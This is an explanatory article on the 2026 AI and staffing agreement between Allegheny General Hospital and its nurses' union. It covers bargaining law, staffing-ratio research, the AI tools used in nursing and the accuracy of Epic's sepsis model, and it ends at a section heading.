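# The 2026 agreement on AI between Allegheny General Hospital and its nurses in Pittsburgh

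## Allegheny General Hospital, its nurses' union and staffing ratios

On October 26, 2026, the nurses of Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that runs until October 13, 2029, and includes the hospital's first agreement on artificial intelligence. Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026) reported the next day that the union says the agreement will protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. A staffing ratio is the maximum number of patients a hospital may assign to one nurse on a given kind of unit, and clinical judgment is a nurse's own assessment of a patient and the resulting care decisions. A week later, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) placed the deal among other recent labor contracts that reflect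 health care workers' worry about AI in medical decisions.

### The hospital, its owner and the union

Allegheny General is on Pittsburgh's North Side. It belongs to Allegheny Health Network (AHN), a hospital system that shares a parent company with the health insurer Highmark. AHN also owns West Penn Hospital, in the city's Bloomfield neighborhood, and Allegheny Valley Hospital, in Natrona Heights, outside Pittsburgh. AHN's main rival is UPMC, a larger system that grew out of the University of Pittsburgh's medical center.

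Most of UPMC's 21,000 nurses have no union, according to the local newsroom PublicSource. An AHN spokesperson said in 2022 that 14,800 of its employees, more than half the workforce, were non-union. AHN told PublicSource that labor relations can work well "without the influence of a third party", but that it respects employees' right to seek representation.

SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, the state's health care branch of the Service Employees International Union, represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General, up from about 1,200 in 2023. They formed their union in 1999. Myra Taylor, a nurse at the hospital and a member of the union's board, told the news site TribLive in early 2026 that "nobody had staffing standards in the state" when the nurses unionized.

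### How nurses and a hospital make a contract

The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law on unions and collective bargaining, covers private hospitals, and Congress extended it to nonprofit hospitals in 1974. Once employees have chosen a union, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency whose members the president appoints, enforces that duty. It has no authority to compel a deal on any subject of bargaining, as it reaffirmed in a 2026 decision summarized by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). When talks stall, the union's main source of leverage is therefore the prospect of a strike.

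Most disputes end before a strike begins. Members first vote on whether to authorize one. If they vote yes, the decision passes to the union's bargaining committee, which must still issue a strike notice, as Joesbury (2026) explained in *Union sets Oct. 15 deadline for AGH contract talks agreement* during the Allegheny General talks. In health care, federal law requires at least ten days between the notice and the walkout, which gives a hospital time to move patients and hire replacements. It also gives both sides a last chance to bargain under pressure. *Controversial Settlement Divides New York Nurses* describes how three New York hospital chains offered to shift their position on staffing if the union withdrew its notice. The offer came within days of the nurses' rallies to deliver the notice, and the union's negotiators agreed.

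If the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, the union's members vote on whether to ratify it. Ratification makes it a collective bargaining agreement, the binding contract between employer and union. The members may be the only people who see the terms before the vote. In 2023 the union at Allegheny General released no details of its tentative agreement until the nurses had voted, according to WESA's *Allegheny General Hospital nurses ratify contract with average 23% pay bump* (2023).

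Allegheny General Hospital and SEIU District 1199P's *Agreement* (2003), which Cornell University's labor library has put online, shows most clearly how the hospital and the union work under a contract. District 1199P was the union's name at the time. The contract ran from October 2003 to October 2006, and later bargaining may have changed any of its terms, but its rules on strikes and disputes are typical. While it was in force, the union could not strike and the hospital could not lock nurses out. Every dispute under the contract went through a grievance procedure instead.

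A nurse who believed the hospital had broken the contract had 15 days to notify her supervisor in writing. If the supervisor's answer did not settle the matter, she could take it to a vice president and then to the director of human resources. Either side could then demand arbitration, in which a neutral outsider hears the case, and the two sides split the cost. The arbitrator's award was final and binding, but the arbitrator had no power "to add to, subtract from or modify" the contract. An arbitrator can therefore enforce an AI clause that bans a particular use of software or promises 60 days' notice, but can do very little to enforce a statement of good intentions.

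### When a hospital must bargain over technology

American union contracts usually have an article on management rights, which lists the decisions that employers keep for themselves. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court addressed which decisions an employer can make without bargaining. A cleaning company had dropped a nursing home as a customer and dismissed its employees there. The Court held that the company could make that decision, which concerned the scope of its business, without bargaining, but still had to bargain over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay.

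An employer may have to bargain over the decision to adopt new technology, or only over its effects. In 1997 the NLRB ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain before installing hidden cameras in a plant, because such surveillance was a condition of employment. By the same reasoning, a program that sets a nurse's patient load or records her at the bedside looks like a change in working conditions, and the hospital would have to bargain over the decision to use it. Adopting a program that only changes how the hospital bills insurers looks like a business decision, so if the program took tasks away from nurses, the union could bargain only over that effect.

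The right to bargain over a decision's effects is much weaker than the right to bargain over the decision itself. An NLRB judge's decision describes an employer that refused to delay a reorganization while the union bargained. The employer agreed to discuss the effects, met the union in August 2023 and largely rejected the union's proposals.

A union can also give up its right to bargain over a decision, and Allegheny General's 2003 contract could be read either way on whether the nurses' union had done so for technology. Its second article reserved certain matters "exclusively to the Hospital", including "utilization of technology", the budget and standards of service. The hospital promised only that it would not use these rights in an "arbitrary or capricious manner". Yet the same article acknowledged the hospital's duty to bargain before it changed any working condition that the contract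 did not already settle, and no provision waived that duty unless the waiver was "clear and explicit". If the hospital had introduced software that assigned patients to nurses, it could have cited its reserved rights, and the union could have cited the duty to bargain.

Which argument wins under federal law has depended on who sits on the Board. The NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard* announced a new test in 2019. Under that test, an employer may act alone if the action falls within the powers that the contract's ordinary language grants to management, so a general phrase about technology might be enough. In December 2024 the Board returned to its older, stricter rule, under which the employer must show that the union clearly and unmistakably gave up its right. The Board had followed that rule for more than 70 years before 2019, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear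 and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*. In *A New NLRB Majority*, a forecast for employers, the law firm Taft considers it likely that the Board's new majority will restore the 2019 test.

This instability gives a union good reason to want its rules on AI in the contract itself, because an employer cannot change a contract midway on its own. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) describes a May 2026 example in which three Texas symphony orchestras, bargaining as one employer, had changed the wage and emergency provisions of their agreement with the musicians' union. The NLRB found that the employer had no right to impose the change and that the union had no obligation even to discuss it. A precise AI clause would have the same protection at Allegheny General until October 2029, whatever happens to the Board's test. Employers' lawyers are also preparing for such clauses. Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets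 the Bargaining Table* (2026), a podcast the law firm released in August, offers advice on the subject from a former chair of the NLRB.

### Staffing ratios in the hospital's contracts

The 2003 contract set out a method for choosing staffing ratios and left the numbers to committees. In each work area, a committee made up of a manager and nurses reviewed records of patient numbers, overtime, agency staff, vacancies and safety incidents. It sent its proposal to a hospital-wide committee on which the union and management had five seats each. The two sides aimed to agree on a ratio for every area within 180 days. If they could not, the hospital set the ratio alone after weighing the nurses' evidence. The first ratio it set could not give nurses more patients than they had under existing practice.

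Once a ratio was in place, the hospital had to keep to it "on a regular, consistent and ongoing basis" and assign each nurse fewer patients when the care was more complex. When an emergency left a unit short, its nurses could declare a "Staffing Alert" by telling the charge nurse, who runs the unit during a shift, and filling in a form. Management then had to confer with them at once about ways to fix the shortage. The article provided no extra pay for nurses who worked short-staffed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia accepted a stricter rule in 2022, which requires it to give nurses significant extra pay when it cannot meet its staffing standards.

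Under the 2003 text, if "significant technological or clinical advances" made a change in the ratios necessary, the parties were to go through the committee process again, and the hospital would decide if they failed to agree. The promise not to worsen existing practice covered only "initially established" ratios, so it probably would not have bound a later revision. The hospital could therefore have argued that new software let each nurse care for more patients, and it might have had the last word. This language may not have survived into the 2020s, but it shows how a technology clause and a staffing ratio can govern the same decision.

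Later contracts gradually tightened the ratios. A two-year agreement with raises in 2014 and 2015 committed the hospital to hiring more staff to help meet them, according to SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *New Contract Overwhelmingly Approved*. By 2017 the ratios covered every inpatient unit. The three-year contract that 1,300 nurses approved on October 30 of that year improved them again, according to SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *1,300 AGH Nurses Approve New Contract!* (2017). The contract also increased starting pay and added raises for long service, but neither side released dollar figures, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported.

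The 2023 round drew far more attention, mostly because of pay. The nurses' 2020 contract was due to expire on October 13 (Ritenbaugh, 2023, *AGH nurses urge call for staffing, safety improvements as negotiations loom*). They agreed to extend it while talks continued, and in October they authorized their committee to call a strike. The two sides reached a deal after a final 26-hour session (Ritenbaugh, 2023, *AGH, nurses strike deal on 3-year contract*). Pay would rise by an average of 23% over three years, and by the end of the contract nurses with a bachelor's degree in nursing would start at a minimum of $40 an hour. Angie Noel, a nurse at the hospital, was earning $31.26 an hour at the time.

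The staffing gains were more modest. SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *Union nurses at Allegheny General Hospital ratify historic contract* (2023) lists improvements to "some" of the ratios and a commitment to hire 70 nurses for a pool trained to work in several departments, which would reduce the use of agency and traveling nurses. The contract also paired similar units, so that nurses sent to cover a gap in another unit would less often have to care for patients unlike their own. AHN called the contract part of a planned investment in its workforce.

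In August 2026 the union's chapter president, flight nurse Annale Yobbi, said the hospital would need dozens more nurses each day to return to the staffing ratios it had agreed to. AHN did not respond directly to the charge, according to *AGH nurses emphasize need for safe staffing levels* (Goldstein, 2026).

### The spread to West Penn and Allegheny Valley

After the 2023 deal, Allegheny General's nurses held Zoom meetings with nurses at other Pittsburgh hospitals whose contracts were about to expire. They shared examples of contract language and advised the other nurses to back every demand with data, PublicSource reported.

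West Penn's nurses had joined the union in August 2020 and ratified their first contract a year later. It gave them annual raises and more say over staffing problems, according to Signorini (2021), in *West Penn Hospital's registered nurses ratify contract with Allegheny Health Network*. In 2024 they rejected one proposal from AHN, authorized a strike, and in September approved a second contract with 90% in favor. It covers nearly 700 nurses and gave them an average raise of 24%, according to Deto, in *West Penn Hospital nurses ratify contract with 24% raises*. By the end of three years, every nurse would earn at least $40 an hour regardless of degree, and those with 20 years' experience would earn at least $50. SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania's *West Penn Nurses Announce Landmark New Agreement* (2024) says the contract improved staffing standards in every department. PublicSource also mentions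 guidelines for newborn intensive care, which a nurse on that unit called unusual.

Allegheny Valley settled in the same week. Its contract covers more than 450 nurses and other hospital workers and raised pay by 16% on average and by as much as 36% for some, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *More than 450 Allegheny hospital workers reach labor deal*. Most of its nurses would reach $40 an hour. There is less evidence here that Allegheny General's ratios had spread, because Becker's list of terms includes new nursing assistant positions on some inpatient units but no ratios. The $40 wage clearly spread from hospital to hospital, and it spread further than the ratios did. Nurses at UPMC's Western Psychiatric Hospital won the wage later that year, but TribLive reported that no UPMC hospital in the region had adopted ratios as of early 2026.

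### What studies found about patients per nurse

Research on patient deaths, as well as the nurses' own exhaustion, supports their case for ratios. The odds of a patient's death rise by 7% with each patient added to a nurse's workload, according to research reported by PublicSource. That figure matches the result of a study of Pennsylvania hospitals that Linda Aiken of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2002. They asked some 10,000 nurses at 168 hospitals how many patients they had cared for on their last shift, then linked the answers to the records of about 232,000 patients who had general, orthopedic or vascular surgery in 1998 and 1999. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for each hospital's size, teaching role and technology, they found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of dying within 30 days of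 admission. Nurses with heavier workloads were also more likely to report burnout and job dissatisfaction.

About 2% of the patients died, so a 7% rise in the odds means between one and two more deaths for every thousand patients. But the study compared different hospitals at a single point in time. Hospitals that hire more nurses may also be better run or better funded in ways the study didn't adjust for, and those differences could explain some of the extra deaths.

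Queensland, Australia, provided stronger evidence because a law changed staffing at some hospitals but not others. From July 2016 the state required adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet*, Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 that the law did not cover, using data from before it took effect and two years after. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals under the law and did not change significantly in the others. When a hospital cut the load by one patient per nurse, the odds of death fell by about 7%, close to the Pennsylvania figure. McHugh and colleagues estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

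The Queensland government did not choose its hospitals at random, and other reforms might have affected them in the same two years. But two studies with different weaknesses produced nearly the same estimate, which is good evidence that fewer patients per nurse saves lives. The evidence for any particular clause in a Pittsburgh contract is less direct, because a clause helps patients only if the hospital brings in the nurses.

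### The dispute over fixed ratios

Hospital managers tend to object to fixing staffing levels in advance, though few deny that staffing matters. UPMC, which is bargaining over a first contract with nurses at its Magee-Womens Hospital, has rejected ratios as rigid and out of step with clinical realities, TribLive reported. The objection is reasonable enough, since six patients who are nearly ready to go home may need less of a nurse's time than three who are deteriorating, and a fixed ratio doesn't account for that difference. UPMC also argues that ratios would do nothing about the industry-wide nursing shortage.

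Nurses can answer the charge that ratios are rigid by pointing out that they are seldom a single number for a whole hospital. The union's proposal at Magee follows the recommendations of professional bodies such as the Association of Women's Health, Obstetric and Neonatal Nurses, which vary by unit and by how ill the patients are. A nurse should have no more than one woman in active labor, for instance. Allegheny General's 2003 contract also set ratios by unit, and it required the hospital to lower the load when care grew more complex. Contracts of this kind therefore adjust to patients' needs, but only by reducing a nurse's load. The hospital may not give a nurse an extra patient even on a quiet night when the work is light. That is a real drawback for the employer, but nurses tend to want the restriction, since a limit that management can lift whenever a unit seems quiet offers them little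 protection on a busy one. Queensland's law took a middle course and applied its ratio to a ward's average, which lets a charge nurse give one colleague five easy patients and another three hard ones.

The union replies that bad staffing causes much of the shortage, because overworked nurses leave. West Penn employed 597 nurses in January 2024 and 675 about a year later, a 13% rise that the union attributes to the new contract. AHN would not confirm the figures and credited several recruitment strategies of its own, PublicSource reported. The same contract raised pay by 24%, so it is unclear how much the ratios contributed to the growth in staff. Results at Western Psychiatric suggest that pay matters a good deal for keeping staff. The main gains there were a 31% raise and a new career ladder, and turnover still fell from 67% to 24%, by the union's count. Better pay and lighter workloads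 probably reinforce each other, and the Pittsburgh contracts have mostly introduced them together, so their effects are hard to separate.

### The software that now enters the argument

Hospitals' complaint that ratios ignore patients' needs has acquired a technical answer, since software can now estimate those needs continuously from the medical record. Such estimates are already common: about 65% of hospitals use predictive models that AI assists, by a figure that Healthcare Brew cites. Four kinds of tool matter most in nurses' contracts:

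- Predictive alerts are warnings from software that estimates a patient's risk, for example of sepsis or a fall, from the medical record.
- Ambient documentation is software that listens to a conversation at the bedside and drafts the clinical note.
- Virtual nursing is nursing work that a nurse elsewhere does over video, sometimes with the support of cameras that use AI.
- Scheduling software sets staffing levels, and can base them on an acuity score, a number for how much nursing care each patient needs.

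## AI in nurses' work, in Pittsburgh and nationally, 2021 to 2026

A nurse can encounter several of these tools in a single shift. Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026) opens with such a nurse, a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences. The tools differ in how much they let the nurse decide. She decides the final wording of a note that software has drafted, but software that sets the number of nurses on a shift has usually done so before she arrives.

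### Predictive alerts

Predictive alerts use data that nurses have often entered themselves. The software reads vital signs, test results, medications and notes from the patient's electronic record. It turns these data into a risk score using a statistical model, which developers build from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and recalculates the score as new entries arrive.

Such a model can weigh many small signs together, which a simple alarm can't do. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a professional organization, gave two examples in the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). In the first, a patient's heart rate climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and finally 125 over six hours, but only the last reading sets off an alarm. In the second, a patient has vomited once and has a borderline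 fever and a slightly fast pulse, none of which is worrying alone. The model can combine these signs with the nurse's typed notes and with an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

The software issues an alert when the score crosses a threshold, and the choice of threshold largely determines how much work the software creates. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. At a high threshold, the software might flag 30 of them and 70 patients who won't develop it. At a lower threshold, it might flag 40 of the 50 and 210 patients who won't. The hospital would find ten more cases, but its nurses would have to answer 140 more false alarms.

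When an alert warns of sepsis, the nurse usually has to reassess the patient, repeat the vital signs and inform a doctor. Some hospitals also require her to draw blood for tests. The alert may appear on her screen or reach her through a colleague elsewhere. At UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, a remote center called 95.4% of inpatient sepsis alerts in fiscal year 2026, according to UCHealth's *Creating space and time for the art of nursing*.

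The software has therefore taken over part of the decision about which patient needs attention first. The nurse can still examine the patient and conclude that nothing is wrong, but what she may do next depends on the hospital's protocol. If she can close the alert by giving a reason, a false alarm takes a few minutes of her time. If the protocol requires a blood test every time, she may need a doctor's agreement to skip it. National Nurses United, a union of more than 225,000 registered nurses, surveyed 2,300 of its members in 2024. 29% of respondents said they could not override the AI with their own clinical judgment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*.

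### Ambient documentation

With ambient documentation, the clinician asks for the patient's consent and records their conversation on a phone or computer. The software transcribes the conversation, selects what is medically relevant and drafts a clinical note. The note enters the patient's record only after the clinician has read, corrected and submitted it. Abridge (2025), a Pittsburgh company and one of the main suppliers, describes its own product this way. On its page for nurses, Abridge also says that they can trace a draft back to the conversation behind it.

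This method suits a visit to a doctor's office, where doctor and patient talk through the problem anyway. Nurses do much of their work without describing it. A nurse may listen to a patient's lungs, check the skin for sores and press an ankle to look for swelling, then enter the results in fixed fields. The software can document these findings only if the nurse says them aloud. Nurses at Reid Health in Indiana had to change their head-to-toe assessment in this way when they started using Abridge. They had previously told patients some of their findings, but in less detail than the software requires, MedCity News (2026) reported. Goettl told Hagland that nursing schools will have to teach students to say their findings aloud. He also considers the software harder to use with children, because it must distinguish the patient from family members.

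Here the software decides, for example, what is small talk and what belongs in the record. The nurse can change any word before she signs, but once she has signed, she is responsible for the note, including any mistake she missed. Omissions are probably harder to catch than errors, because nothing on the screen draws her attention to a remark the software left out.

A related tool summarizes the patient's chart for the nurse taking over at the end of a shift. That nurse is less able to correct the summary because she may not have met the patient yet.

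### Virtual nursing and cameras

Virtual nursing mostly moves tasks that require conversation but no physical contact from bedside nurses to remote nurses, who work at home or in an office. Much of it needs no AI. At University Hospitals in Ohio, virtual staff help with admissions, discharges, medication checks and teaching patients and families, according to Becker's Hospital Review. During an admission, the remote nurse can ask about allergies and past illnesses and type the answers while the bedside nurse attends to someone else.

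Virtual nurses at Henry Ford Jackson Hospital in Michigan spent more than 600 hours on calls with about 1,350 patients in August 2025, the program's first full month, according to Henry Ford Health's *New virtual nurses provide extra layer of support for patients* (2025). That averages about 27 minutes per patient.

Some hospitals also use AI software to monitor patients' rooms. At Virtua Health in New Jersey, the cameras can zoom in far enough for remote staff to see a patient's pupils. A separate sensor combines laser distance measurements with thermal imaging to help staff follow movement, Health Facilities Management reported. The hospital chain Ardent Health is installing AI monitoring in more than 2,000 rooms to detect falls and help prevent bedsores, according to *Ardent Expands AI Virtual Nursing in 2,000 Hospital Rooms*. A fall alert from a camera works much like a sepsis alert,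 except that the software looks for movements, such as a patient sitting up at the edge of the bed, and the nurse has seconds to respond.

Cameras also change the job of the sitter, a staff member who stays with a confused or unsteady patient to prevent a fall. A "telesitter" does this by video for many patients at once. No one can watch 20 screens closely, so the software's alerts in effect determine which patient the telesitter looks at. She can dismiss an alert after a glance at the picture, but she is much less likely to notice a patient the software has failed to flag. The nurse on the ward, who receives only the warning, is even less likely to notice.

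Hospitals differ on when the cameras may run. University Hospitals turns on cameras and audio only with permission. At Virtua, a remote caregiver who wants to talk must first "knock" on the screen, and the patient then starts the video. Fall-detection software can't work that way because it has to monitor patients continuously.

### Scheduling software

Software that schedules nurses first forecasts how much care a unit will need, then assigns nurses to match. The forecast might draw on past admissions, the day of the week and planned operations. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a 2026 review, found that researchers most often used machine learning to forecast demand and staffing, and commonly used optimization algorithms to build rosters and allocate shifts.

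An acuity score turns the expected number of patients into hours of work. On a unit with 24 patients, the software might rate 12 as needing two hours of a nurse's time each during a 12-hour shift, eight as needing three hours and four as needing six. That adds up to 72 hours of care, or six nurses working 12 hours each. The optimization program then picks six nurses who have the right qualifications and enough rest since their last shift, and tries to respect their requests for days off.

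The result depends heavily on the scores. If the software rated the four sickest patients at three hours instead of six, the total would fall to 60 hours and the unit would get five nurses, each with nearly five patients. A staffing ratio of one nurse to four patients would still require six nurses. Staffing ratios in a contract like Allegheny General's therefore set a minimum that the software's scores cannot lower.

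Managers and charge nurses used to judge how heavy a shift would be, and the software now makes that judgment. A manager can usually change the schedule before approving it. The nurse who works the shift has less power over this tool than over the other three, because she can't override a colleague's absence and can only report that the unit is short. Nurses also told Healthcare Brew that scheduling tools had put them on the wrong shifts.

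AI scheduling appears less mature than the other tools. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, another 2026 review, found that much of the evidence came from models, prototypes and opinion surveys rather than from use across whole organizations.

### How many hospitals use AI

The newest national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association, the industry's main trade group, ran from April to October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals and weighted them to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some AI. Generative AI, which produces new text and includes ambient documentation, was in use at 77%, and predictive AI at 69%. The survey also asked about particular uses, several of which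 involve nurses:

| Use of AI, 2025 | Share of US hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ambient documentation | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or falls | 70% |
| Support for clinical decisions | 54% |
| Drafting discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarizing charts for nursing handoff | 33% |

A hospital counts as a user even if only some of its doctors have the tool, so the 73% for ambient documentation doesn't mean that nurses at those hospitals use it. The survey also has no figure for nurse scheduling. It found that 53% of hospitals used AI to "facilitate scheduling", but the question's examples were missed appointments and the use of reserved time blocks.

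Growth since 2021 is harder to establish. The association first asked about predictive models in its technology survey in 2023, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, so the survey has no figure for 2021. The association's data for 2022 cover a narrower set of operational tasks, such as predicting patient demand. Fewer than one hospital in five used AI for any of them, and about one in ten used it to schedule staff.

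Predictive AI was already widespread by then. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) reported that 66% of hospitals used predictive models within their electronic records in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Richwine and colleagues reported 57% for 2025, but this is weak evidence of a decline because they counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while ONC left them out.

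Generative AI has spread much faster. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used it within their electronic records in 2024, and estimated that about half would by the end of 2025. The comparable figure for 2025 was 61%, or 77% including tools that run outside the record.

In 2025, hospitals that belonged to a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI, after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, finances and other differences. Hospitals with electronic records from Epic, the market leader, were 21 points more likely to use predictive AI than those with other suppliers. Both of Pittsburgh's large hospital systems use Epic.

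### What Allegheny Health Network uses

The most visible AI at Allegheny Health Network (AHN) is in its patient rooms. In 2024, AHN tried virtual nursing at Forbes Hospital, east of Pittsburgh, with remote nurses handling admissions, discharges and record-keeping. In February 2025, it began installing screens, cameras and sensors from care.ai at Forbes and Wexford hospitals. AHN planned to equip about 1,600 rooms in ten hospitals within 18 months and employ about 40 remote nurses, who would work from home or from offices on the North Side (Allegheny Health Network, 2025). Patients must opt in to a virtual visit.

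Forty is a small number for Allegheny Health Network (AHN), which has about 6,000 nurses according to its *2024 Nursing Annual Report*. The plan began with two-way video. AI sensors to detect movements that might lead to a fall would come in a second phase.

That second phase has begun. In 2026 PublicSource reported that care.ai cameras were already active at AHN and that the network had fitted about two-thirds of its rooms. AHN expected to finish by the end of the year, a few months later than planned. Richard Medford, AHN's chief digital information officer, said the system is meant to warn a nurse 45 seconds before a patient falls, and that one telesitter could now monitor 20 patients. AHN also intends to let specialists in Pittsburgh see patients at its more remote hospitals by video, but Medford said it had not yet done so.

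The effect on Allegheny General's nurses is less clear. AHN named four other hospitals as the first to receive the equipment. It listed emergency departments and general medical and surgical units among the first locations, with intensive care possibly to follow. Neither its announcement nor PublicSource's report gives a number of rooms for Allegheny General.

Doctors were the first to use Abridge at AHN. A neurologist told PublicSource that she started using it there in 2024, after several colleagues had. In August 2025 AHN's parent, Highmark Health, announced a deal to extend the software across the network. A month later about 400 AHN providers in more than 40 specialties were using it, according to CBS News' *Allegheny Health Network teams with Pittsburgh-based AI company to advance documentation*. The rollout started in outpatient offices, and nurses were to receive the software "eventually".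 Late in 2025 AHN still planned to bring it to inpatient and emergency care during 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network explores ambient AI for population health*. When AHN's hospital nurses prepared to bargain, ambient documentation for them was still an announced plan, but the cameras were already in use.

The deal with Abridge is also meant to help with prior authorization, the approval that insurers often require before they will cover a treatment. Abridge and Highmark, which insures about half of AHN's patients, are developing software that compares the conversation in the exam room with Highmark's requirements and prompts the doctor for anything missing. The tool concerns doctors more than nurses, but it would use a recording of a medical visit for insurance approval as well as for the patient's record.

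There is less detail about predictive alerts at AHN. Medford told Becker's that he wanted to use more of Epic's predictive and other AI features, which suggests that the network already had some. That would be normal, since 90% of hospitals using the market leader's records system used predictive AI in 2024, according to ONC. Medford also hoped to let nurses ask questions about hospital policy through the room cameras, using AI models that AHN had developed. He described a command center, due to open in the first half of 2026, that would use Epic software to manage transfers and capacity. Such a center can affect nurses' workloads by sending patients to their units, even if it doesn't set their schedules.

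### What UPMC uses

Abridge supplies both UPMC and its rival, but UPMC has a longer history with the company and a financial interest in it. UPMC's investment arm was an original investor in Abridge in 2018, and UPMC was among the first hospital systems to test the software. Shiv Rao, Abridge's co-founder and chief executive, is a cardiologist at UPMC and previously worked for the investment arm.

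By mid-2025 about 1,700 UPMC providers had used ambient documentation software, either Abridge or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, according to *Ambient AI at UPMC* (2025), a sponsored article from Digital Health Insights. That October Abridge (2025) announced that UPMC would extend Abridge's software to more than 12,000 clinicians by 2026. Doctors in 44 specialties, including obstetrics, were already using it. The announcement doesn't mention nurses, and the 12,000 figure is a target, not a count of daily users.

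Not all clinicians at UPMC use AI. Melissa DeiCas, a nurse-midwife at Magee-Womens Hospital, told PublicSource that she had adopted none of the tools and felt no pressure from management to do so. But she worried about future pressure to shorten visits and see more patients. UPMC did not reply when PublicSource asked what role AI might play in easing its staff shortage.

Nurses elsewhere in Pennsylvania are already using ambient documentation in large numbers. HealthTech (2026) reported that Penn Medicine in Philadelphia had developed it for more than 600 nurses by August 2026 and aimed to deploy it fully that fall.

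### Why hospitals adopt the tools

Hospitals most often say they want to reduce paperwork. The chief nursing officer at Forbes Hospital said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network to roll out ‘smart’ patient rooms* that an admission briefing can take a nurse about 45 minutes and a discharge 20 to 30. AHN puts the total at about 2.5 hours of a typical 12-hour shift. It reported that the Forbes trial let bedside nurses spend more time with patients and miss fewer lunches. The share of patients who left before 11 a.m. also grew by almost 20%, which frees beds earlier in the day.

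A second reason is earlier warning. AHN hopes cameras will warn staff before a patient falls, and Goettl calls sepsis prediction one of the exciting uses of AI. The case for these alerts is medical and depends on how often they are right. Studies of their accuracy have had mixed results.

Hospitals also cite staff shortages. Pennsylvania's labor department estimates that the state's hospitals will need nearly 9,000 more registered nurses each year through 2032, PublicSource reported. Hospitals argue that AI will keep nurses from leaving by reducing tedious work, though it can't fill those jobs. UPMC gave shortages and burnout as its reasons for using Abridge in central Pennsylvania. AHN's chief nurse executive, Angela Costa, said that remote work lets experienced nurses extend their careers. This is plausible, especially for nurses who can no longer manage 12 hours on their feet.

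Hospitals mention cost less often in public statements, but some cite it openly. MetroHealth in Cleveland chose its smart-room platform partly for "staffing efficiency and cost reduction", according to *MetroHealth to roll out 500 smart rooms* in Becker's Hospital Review. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, a November 2026 article on nurse staffing, describes a large emergency department that used predictions to set its staffing. The department's study reported a lower hourly cost for nurses as its main result, with no measurable harm to patient flow.

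If remote nurses took over all 2.5 hours of each bedside nurse's admission and discharge work, five bedside nurses would together gain 12.5 hours, slightly more than one nurse's shift. The hospital could keep all five and give patients more attention, or it could save money by assigning four nurses to the same patients. A staffing ratio rules out the second option if each nurse already has the maximum number of patients.

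SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania told PublicSource that AI might bring benefits but warned that hospitals could give more tasks to "fewer health care workers". Medford said that leaders, including himself, must insist that time saved "doesn't necessarily mean more patients". AHN's nurses could not enforce this assurance through arbitration unless it became part of a contract.

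## What trials, field studies and surveys found, 2021 to 2026

### Epic's first sepsis model

In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an outside test of the sepsis model built into Epic's electronic records. Epic had released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The researchers compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's medical center in 2018 and 2019.

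Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 6.6%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left 83% of those without sepsis unflagged (its specificity).

By those three figures, 88% of the alerts were false. In 1,000 stays, about 66 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, or 22. It also flags 17% of the other 934, or 159, so 159 of the 181 flagged patients don't have sepsis. The paper's raw counts give the same rate, since 843 of the 6,971 patients the model flagged had sepsis. Most alerts were false despite the model's 83% specificity because patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1.

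Many of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Epic had reported much better accuracy. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and the codes are a poor guide to when an infection became dangerous. Timing matters because the first model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. A patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and a test that ignored timing would count the resulting alert as a success.

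Researchers from the University of Michigan and two other universities later found that the model's accuracy also varied by hospital. It was lower where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Large teaching hospitals such as Allegheny General treat many such patients.

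### The second version and its rivals

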